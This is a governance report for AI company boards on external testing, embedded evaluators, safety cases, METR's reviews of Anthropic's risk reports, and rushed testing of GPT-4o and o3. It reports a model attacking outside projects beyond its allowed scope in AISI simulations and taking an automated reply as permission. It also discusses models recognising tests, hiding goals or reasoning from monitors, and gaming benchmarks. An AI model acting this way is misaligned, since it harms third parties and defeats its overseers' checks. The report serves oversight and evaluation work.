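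| What counted | Actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to | An attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% of tasks | 29.2% of runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.135% of tasks | 6.3% of runs |

GPT-5.5 never attempted such an attack, although AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. The rates for all three models may be too low, because some runs ended before the model had finished.

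The standard instructions listed the networks that Astra was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet. When the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. These runs used the ten scenarios that had prompted such attacks most in early testing. In the same scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. The only reply Astra got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs.

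The main reason for doubt is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. Its written reasoning frequently discussed whether parts of the environment were real, and it sometimes caught errors in the simulation. Souly and colleagues believe this suspicion may have driven some of the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged that nothing was real, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about real use. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning. "It still attacks, including targets it stated were real," he wrote in a post quoted in Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

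A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that behaves badly when it thinks it is in a test could do real damage if it makes this mistake. OpenAI's good results are also less certain when a model suspects it is being tested.

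Both sets of results can be accurate, because a model can improve on ordinary work and get worse in a rare situation. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 10,000 resembled AISI's scenarios. In a million tasks, OpenAI's rates would mean about 630 serious flags for Astra and 1,350 for Sol. The 100 tasks like AISI's would add about 29 attacks by Astra and 6 by Sol. Astra would still have less than half as many problems as Sol overall, but it would attempt nearly five times as many of the worst attacks. OpenAI's classifiers would probably block many of these attacks.

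OpenAI's honeypot test is harder to reconcile with AISI's finding. It also used extremely difficult cyber tasks without the usual safeguards, yet Astra never attacked the planted targets. Those targets were two services inside the test environment, whereas AISI's were outside projects on the internet. Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning to stay within its limits in general, though this is a guess. OpenAI's system card warns that the honeypot provides limited evidence about other tasks.

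That system card also disclosed an early version of AISI's finding. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, and in 2 of 500 with clearer instructions. AISI later made its simulations more realistic, which may explain part of the rise to 29.2%. When the card was written, AISI was still investigating Astra's suspicions. In a findings record, this would have been an open item for the people deciding on the launch to accept or not.

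The shorter safety overview said that Astra was stronger at "staying within its authorized scope" but did not mention AISI's result, which cast doubt on that claim. A director who received only a summary like this would have seen the claim without the best evidence against it. It would have been more accurate to say that Astra kept to its limits more often than Sol in OpenAI's tests of coding and office work, but less often in AISI's simulations of hard cyber challenges. Directors can ask management to attach every outside tester's own summary, unedited, to the launch paper.

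### The terms on which outsiders test

The value of an outside test depends on what the company allowed the testers to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives three purposes for such tests: to validate safety claims, protect against blind spots, and make capabilities and risks more transparent. Testers can check a claim if they have access to the model and a clear statement of the claim, but to find a blind spot they need the freedom to look where the company didn't ask them to.

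Apollo Research had three days to test Astra before its release, and for two of them it had fast access to a version with visible reasoning. It never had access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing period was short. A launch paper that included only the low rates would be accurate but would omit that caveat.

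An outside tester can have good access to a model without being free to publish what it finds. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. Outsiders can't tell whether such a review changed anything, but a director can ask for the draft METR submitted and compare it with the published version.

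Since then, companies have started to let evaluators work in their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the final checkpoint arrive too late. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and evaluators can't test those procedures by prompting the model.

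On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six evaluators company equipment and workspace, and it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic also holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. METR had previously reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports.

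A developer's right to redact can keep important evidence out of an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated November 5, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

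Anthropic has a fair reason to keep these pages from the public, since a published training method would help every competitor, but that reason doesn't apply to its own directors. A board at any company with embedded evaluators should receive the unredacted report and a list of what the company removed from the public one. If management sends directors the public version because it is shorter, the directors will judge the conclusions without most of the evidence.

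OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs in training, evaluations and internal use that models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them. The team will also check whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception and manipulation. That review could be particularly useful to directors, because claims like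 "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" depend on those evaluations.

The pilot attracted criticism because Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and their planned work but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's September 12 pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, the White House accord, and Mowshowitz found that plausible.

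A narrow scope can be a strength, because six weeks on one question may produce a firmer answer than six months of general access. But management may later cite the review as evidence for something outside its scope, for example by telling the board that "four independent organisations assessed the model". Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and a director should read that explanation before the findings.

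### The auditors promised by December 31

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 made a voluntary pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

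This order matters to a board because an AI auditor who starts work in December may have only the company's own safety policy to audit against. A clean report would then mean that the company had followed its own rules, whereas a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed rules that the company did not write. A director should ask what the auditor will audit against, and whether the contract requires another review once the new standards exist.

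Who chooses the auditor also matters, because an auditor who answers to management may hesitate to criticise it. In listed American companies, the audit committee therefore hires the financial auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. The accord's deadline leaves boards less than four weeks to arrange something similar, and management will probably have candidates ready. The safety committee could still approve the contract, require the auditor to report directly to the committee, and bar management from ending the contract without the committee's consent.

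Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This approach would suit a board, whose directors could give the auditor the most important sentences in the launch recommendation and ask which of them the evidence supports.

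### Speaking to testers without management

Audit committees routinely meet their financial auditors without executives present. Directors can ask for the same with red-teamers, embedded assessors and outside laboratories. A confidentiality agreement with the company shouldn't normally stop a tester from talking to its board. Some testers will be unsure, so the company's lawyers should confirm in writing before the meeting that testers may talk to the board. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover discussions with employees and the handling of disputes. A director there should check that the protocols also give assessors a way to reach the Safety and Security Committee.

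In half an hour, a director can ask an outside tester a few questions that only an outsider can answer. The director can ask what the tester requested and didn't get, whether the company asked the tester to change or remove anything, and whether the launch paper describes the findings as the tester would. The director should show the tester the relevant paragraph of the paper when asking the last question. If OpenAI's committee had shown AISI the sentence about Astra's scope, the committee would probably have heard about the simulations right away.

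If management refuses to allow a private meeting, the board should ask why, since the testers' availability is unlikely to be the reason. Even in a private meeting, testers may hold back, because most depend on the company for their next round of access, and some for their fees. They will find it easier to be candid if the committee, rather than the executive whose model they tested, decides whether to invite them again.

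## Whether the safety case is finished and holds

A company needs an argument to get from test scores and red-team findings to the conclusion that it can release the model. A safety case sets out that argument so that other people can look for its weak steps. If management says the safety case is "complete", a director should find out how much of the work is done and which step, if wrong, would invalidate the rest.

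### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. Britain's nuclear industry developed them after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Offshore oil companies had to write them after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into that disaster recommended that each operator show the regulator how it kept its own installation safe, rather than only that it had followed general rules. Air traffic control and some military aircraft programmes also use safety cases, but regulators certify passenger aircraft mostly against detailed rules.

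The claim in a safety case is only that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Just as an oil platform's safety case covers that platform with its equipment and crew, a model's safety case covers one version with a particular set of tools and users. If the company later lets the model browse the web, or sells it to customers whose identity nobody has checked, someone has to make the argument again.

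*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for the AI industry, recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. Unlike an offshore operator, which has to persuade a regulator, an AI company usually judges its own safety case, so the board may be the last body that can send it back before the release.

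### How the argument fits together

A safety case starts with a top claim. Below it are the subclaims that would make it true, and below those is the evidence. Careful authors also list the doubts that would defeat each step, which safety engineers call defeaters.

Suppose a company's top claim is "this model gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon". The company could argue for it in two ways. It could show that the model, even without safeguards, would add little to what a novice can find with a search engine. Or it could accept that the model is able to help and show that safeguards keep novices from using that ability. Either argument would be enough, but the safeguards argument needs four steps to hold at once. In this example, the main safeguard is a filter, a separate program that checks every request and answer it receives.

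| Argument | Step | Evidence | What would defeat it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model adds little to a search engine | A trial in which novices planned laboratory work with and without the model | Novices do clearly better with the model | Defeated, because they did |
| Safeguards | The filter blocks dangerous requests | 2 of 1,000 test requests got past it on the release candidate | Real requests look unlike the test requests | Supported |
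| Safeguards | Novices can't get round the filter | Ten testers without biology training, with 40 hours each | A tester succeeds | Pending, with results due in six days |
| Safeguards | Every request goes through the filter | None | Some customers reach the model by another route | Assumed |
| Safeguards | Staff close new jailbreaks within a day | Four successful drills | A drill fails, for example at a weekend | Supported |

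The failed trial has removed the argument about ability, so the top claim now depends entirely on safeguards. All the evidence about safeguards concerns the filter, which does nothing about a request that never reaches it. If a cloud partner offers the model without the filter, the evidence from the test requests, the ten testers and the four drills does not apply to that partner's customers. A covering paper that summarised the case as "one issue, one item pending, otherwise on track" would hide how much depends on the assumed step.

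A small gap in the filter can greatly increase the number of dangerous requests that succeed. If 3% of dangerous requests bypass the filter and the model answers all of those, about 3.2% of dangerous requests will succeed instead of 0.2%, or sixteen times as many. The increase could be even larger, because this figure is based on people finding the unfiltered route by chance, and someone who knew about it would use it every time.

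*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of that name, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed. The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Any argument that assumed the classifiers had no gaps would have been wrong on that point during those months.

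An assumed step is often easy to check. In the invented example, an engineer could take a harmless request that the filter is set to block, send it through every app, programming interface and partner, and see which ones answer it. Such steps tend to go unchecked because each team thinks another team has checked them. A director can find them by asking which single fact, if it were wrong, would change management's conclusion, and who last confirmed that fact.

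An argument gets weaker as it needs more steps, even if each step is well supported. A director who is 95% sure of each of four necessary steps should be only about 81% sure of all four, if the steps are independent (0.95⁴). A separate argument for the same conclusion strengthens the case. If the company had two independent arguments, each with about an 81% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be about 97%. The failed trial therefore weakened the company's case by more than the loss of one row in the table suggests.

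### What companies have in place of a full safety case

OpenAI's Safeguards Report, which pairs each way that severe harm could occur with a safeguard, contains much of the material for a safety case. In its guidelines of September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI still treats full safety cases as a goal. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

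These guidelines concern training, which is a sensible place to start because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. But a safety case for a training run doesn't cover a release, which adds millions of users, some of them hostile, and different tools and safeguards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a process that covers models the company has deployed externally, but covers internal models only in some cases, when the concern is that a model might evade oversight. A director at OpenAI should ask for the documents on training and on release, and check who assessed the period in between.

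Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a full safety case. Its policy requires it to specify each threat, present the evidence about its models, describe how well its safeguards work, assess the absolute risk that remains, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. In each report, Anthropic must also review whether its decisions to use new models internally since the last report still seem reasonable. Directors at any company would find this review useful, because it shows how good management's earlier judgements were.

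The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and its section on misalignment contains eight numbered claims. In one of them, Anthropic concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a serious and widespread tendency to misbehave that the company has failed to detect, is very unlikely. The four subclaims supporting this conclusion are all weaker than it. Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

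Together the four subclaims might justify the stronger conclusion, but they may share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would undermine the subclaim based on its alignment assessment. It could also undermine the one based on experience with earlier models, because that experience comes partly from similar assessments. Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if this kind of misalignment exists, so the safety case depends mostly on the claim that it doesn't exist.

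A director can't be expected to work out from 186 pages, the night before a vote, whether the safety case is finished and holds. The authors could provide a one-page outline of the argument showing the status of each step, so that the director could read only the pages that support the most important steps.

### What "finished" should mean

Management may call a safety case finished when the authors have stopped writing. A director needs a more exact status, with a date.

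A safety case is a draft while evidence for some of its steps is still to come. Management can reasonably show the board a draft, as long as it says what it will do if the remaining results are bad. In the example above, a launch set for seven days' time would leave one day to respond if a tester got round the filter. For each necessary step, a complete case either has evidence or names a person who accepted the lack of it. Completeness has little to do with whether the argument is right. An executive could complete the biological weapons case by accepting the unverified filter, but any gap in the filter would be just as dangerous as before.

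A safety case has been internally challenged if somebody who didn't write it has tried to refute it, with the objections and answers on record. Anthropic published an internal review by two other researchers alongside its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The August 2026 report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude's review may catch mistakes, but a board shouldn't count it as an independent challenge, since the report is about the risk from Claude models.

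A safety case can be called "externally reviewed" even if the reviewers disagreed with it or saw only part of it. A director should ask which sections they read, what evidence they saw beyond the text, and what they concluded about each main claim.

A safety case can pass all these stages and still be out of date. Anthropic's August report described its models as of July 15. METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20 and its review of the section on automated research on November 5. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. Management could truthfully have told the board that day that "METR has reviewed our Risk Report", but the reviewed argument described models from nearly seventeen weeks earlier.

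A safety case can also stop holding when the model hasn't changed. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed the claims that would have to remain true for its assessment to apply to other models in the near future. METR thought the list should include the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage. A new sales contract could therefore weaken the safety case. Directors can ask for a list of events that would require the case to be reviewed again, and for the name of the person watching for them.

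### What METR found when it checked Anthropic's arguments

METR's reviews of Anthropic are some of the best public examples of outsiders testing this sort of claim. Two concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Opus 4.6. A third, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined the danger of AI taking over research. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the argument about misalignment.

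| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict | What METR relied on | Changes and redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low risk, but not fully negligible | Agreed | The models' limited abilities and experience with earlier models | Anthropic revised its report; METR judged the small redactions justified |
| March 2026, sabotage | Very low risk, but not negligible | Agreed, but uncertain about one of four main claims | Partly, weeks of public use without a major incident | Anthropic revised its report, which had five redactions |
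| May 2026, automated research | Very low risk | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | METR's own tests and months of public use | METR expected Anthropic to correct a survey result; Anthropic redacted nothing from the review |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low risk | Agreed as a best guess, but found the argument inadequate | The models' limited abilities | METR made minor wording changes; Anthropic redacted nothing from the review |

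Management could truthfully tell the board that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all four reviews, but that would be misleading. In the October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic had probably reached the right conclusion without an adequate argument for it. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

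The distinction matters most for the next model. If a company has shown that its safeguards work, much of that evidence may still apply to a more capable model, but evidence that the current model is safe because it isn't very capable will not. A board that noted only "METR agrees that risk is low" might approve the next launch relying on safeguards that METR had not found convincing.

#### A search that the model might evade

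In the March 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's alignment assessment had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous, coherent goals of its own. But METR was "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. If the model could hide them, an assessment that found nothing would be weak evidence, just as the filter tests in the invented example would be if some requests never reached the filter.

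METR's main concern was that the model might recognise tests and behave differently in them. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested it might have missed more. METR had raised a related doubt about the 2025 pilot, where Anthropic argued that a model would need to reason in writing to work out how to hide bad motives effectively, and that monitors would probably notice. METR replied that the model might learn to hide them by habit during training, and could then do so without writing anything down.

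#### The survey of sixteen employees

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. To show that the model couldn't automate AI research, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Five people initially chose something else. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and said they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the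 five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Its larger objection was that the survey couldn't support a conclusion of "very low" risk even if everyone answered honestly. Anthropic had also argued that its model couldn't fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction, and that this might be dangerous too. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

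A director with no technical training could have spotted part of this by asking to see the survey form. If the lowest answer on the form is "below 50%", the survey can't show that a risk is very low, however many people respond.

#### Answers that changed when someone checked

For the 2025 pilot, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on, and asked the company to confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training. Another was that METR had enough access to get the same performance from the model as Anthropic's staff could.

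Anthropic at first indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave it out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. Over the process, the number of significant issues in METR's review fell from six to three.

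Questions had a similar effect the following year. Anthropic told METR that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had then done a basic check of those by hand, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more suspicious that the other experiments had undiscovered errors.

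None of this suggests that Anthropic was trying to deceive anyone. People often give a confident answer from memory and find out more when they have to support it. A board can use the same method by asking management to confirm in writing the few facts its argument depends on, then asking the engineers the same questions before they see management's answers.

#### Evidence that no board has on launch day

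METR wrote its verdicts after the models were in public use, so it had evidence that a board does not have before release. In March 2026, it said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities. In May, it relied partly on the fact that months had passed without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

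Directors who vote before a release have no such record. METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's evidence would have been good enough on launch day, and METR indicated in the May review that it would not have been. When management cites an outside review of an earlier model, a director should ask how much of the reviewer's confidence came from what happened after the release.

#### What the public versions left out

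Redactions made little difference in the early reviews. The pilot report omitted details of training methods and of how the models differed, and METR thought publishing them would help competitors more than readers. Anthropic said that four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR quibbled with the label on the safety redaction but didn't think publishing any of the five passages would significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk.

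The withheld material mattered more by October 2026, when examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and wrote it before METR's staff gained wider access to the company. In its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Directors who read the full version will therefore probably find more doubt in it as well as more detail.

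Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both the May and October reviews, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. As long as a company can veto publication, its directors should ask whether any review was written but never published.

### The case against safety cases

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. In 2009, an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had been flying for more than thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and a further 30% "unclassified", yet the ministry's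 project team and its independent adviser accepted the work as finished.

Haddon-Cave's criticism applies to the method as well as to the people who used it. If a company asks staff to show that something is safe, they will tend to look for evidence that it is. Anthropic's survey had some of the same fault. In one table, Anthropic asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see", and it followed up only with respondents whose answers implied more risk. If it had questioned the other eleven just as closely, some might have become more worried.

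Haddon-Cave suggested the name "risk case" to keep authors' minds on what could go wrong. Anthropic uses a similar title, "Risk Report", but a better title won't remove the bias. It helps more to have a researcher who didn't write the safety case write the strongest argument that the model is dangerous, and to give the board both papers. Whoever writes the safety case should also say in advance what result would prove it wrong. METR noted that Anthropic had not specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Without such a standard, Anthropic's staff could dismiss each incident as too minor to matter.

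AI companies also lack the failure data that aviation engineers have. Designers of passenger aircraft have to show that a catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable, which usually means less than about one in a billion flight hours. They can calculate this partly from the failure rates of components that have been in service for years. A frontier model has no components with known failure rates, and the company may replace it within months.

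Cotra (2026) takes this objection further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has improved its behaviour or only taught it to game the test. She thinks outside groups could usefully evaluate safety cases, but worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" them, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

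Cotra is right that nobody can certify a frontier model the way a regulator certifies an aircraft, and a board should distrust any launch paper that gives a precise probability of catastrophe. But the company will decide whether to release the model even if there is no safety case. If nobody writes the argument down, it will have the same gaps, and directors will find them harder to see. A written case is useful even when it fails, because the board can see which step failed.

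More operating experience would not solve the whole problem either. The Nimrod's thirty years of flying wrongly persuaded people that it was safe. A model's first few weeks in public without a major incident should count for much less as evidence that it is safe.

Companies can learn more from the failures they do have. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers. Incident investigations are also one of the three parts of OpenAI's guidelines. A board can ask management to trace each incident to the step it contradicts in the safety case. If some requests bypassed a filter, for example, staff would mark the claim "every request goes through the filter" as defeated in every safety case that relies on it, including those for models already on sale.

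## How much time testing had

A safety case can only use results from tests that finish before launch. When management tells a board that testers had enough time, a director should find out who chose the length of the testing period, and whether they chose it before anyone could test the model. The best-known example of a short testing period is the one for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024.

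### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* published an account of GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, said that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the new tests for catastrophic risks to meet that date. Testers fitted the tests into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

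OpenAI invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before testing began. One anonymous source said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process." Staff expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety process as an afterthought.

A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave a more favourable account. He agreed that the evaluations took place in one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was long enough to complete them. He had realised in April that time would be tight and agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests produced an alarming result, OpenAI would release an older version of GPT-4o, which his team had finished testing. Starting a few weeks before the launch, the team held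 practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to start "the moment we have the model". These preparations cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and had at first held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. It would also allow more time in future. The preparedness representative said the team had told itself, "Let's not do it again."

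Both sides therefore agree about the week and disagree about whether it was enough. The party is fairly weak evidence, since venues have to be booked in advance and, under the fallback plan, OpenAI would have had something to launch even if the newest version failed. The representative's own defence is more revealing, because if the team was still waiting for the model a few weeks before the launch, the leaders had chosen the date before the release candidate existed. The warning to the advisory group meant that the people checking the team's work would also have to hurry.

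The fallback plan was a good idea because it gave OpenAI an option besides launching a model with alarming test results or cancelling the event. Its value depended on how thoroughly the team had tested the earlier version, and on whether anyone could recognise an alarming result within the week. A board that hears of such a plan should ask to see the earlier version's test results and ask what finding would trigger the switch.

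The week that the *Post* reports covers GPT-4o's evaluations for catastrophic risk, while the several months of red-teaming that OpenAI reports cover versions of the model that it was still changing, so the two accounts are consistent. A board could therefore have heard from an executive that testing took months and from an engineer that it took a week, with both telling the truth.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

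The week has since become part of several lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Sam Altman learned Google would unveil a new Gemini model on May 14, 2024, and moved GPT-4o's launch, planned for later that year, up to May 13. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time for red-teaming.

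The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, makes nearly the same allegations. It names Altman as a defendant and lists selling a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" as one of the unfair practices it alleges. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit from the same month, also alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and that months of testing were cut to a week.

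These suits are not three more confirmations of the one-week figure. The Raines' lawyers attribute it to "reports". Florida quotes the same anonymous employee as the *Post*, citing a July 2024 news article. It pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", meaning the state believes it but doesn't claim to know it first-hand. Both complaints also quote William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch, so he was describing a wider pattern he had seen at the company.

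The suits also allege that Google's event determined the date and that Altman refused a request for more time, neither of which is in the *Post*'s story. The second allegation would matter a great deal to a board because, if true, it would mean the chief executive knew his testers thought the period was too short. Emails or testimony could settle it, but neither the Raines nor Florida names a source.

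Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that it misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The states filed separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that they share the same counsel and that their complaints have long passages in common. Texas has also sued, under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in November, alleging inadequate safeguards in development (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

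OpenAI told the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it would work with states on industry-wide policies. This reply concerned the product's current safeguards. Held had already denied that the company cut corners in the week of testing in 2024.

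The lawsuits give directors at any AI company a reason to want a dated testing log, even if the launch goes well. If a lawyer later claims that testing was cut from months to a week, the company can use the log to show when the testing took place. Without it, the company would have to rely on people's memories.

### From six months to a few days

The next reports concerned o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was preparing to release in spring 2025. That April, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Its sources were eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to a ZDNET article reposted as Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They told the newspaper that they had "just days" for evaluations that normally get several months. One person testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology]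 was less important." Some testers had less than a week, as City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* also reports.

GPT-4's testers had six months, and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that they found dangerous capabilities only after two months. If OpenAI had given them a week, or even a month, it might have launched GPT-4 without knowing about those capabilities.

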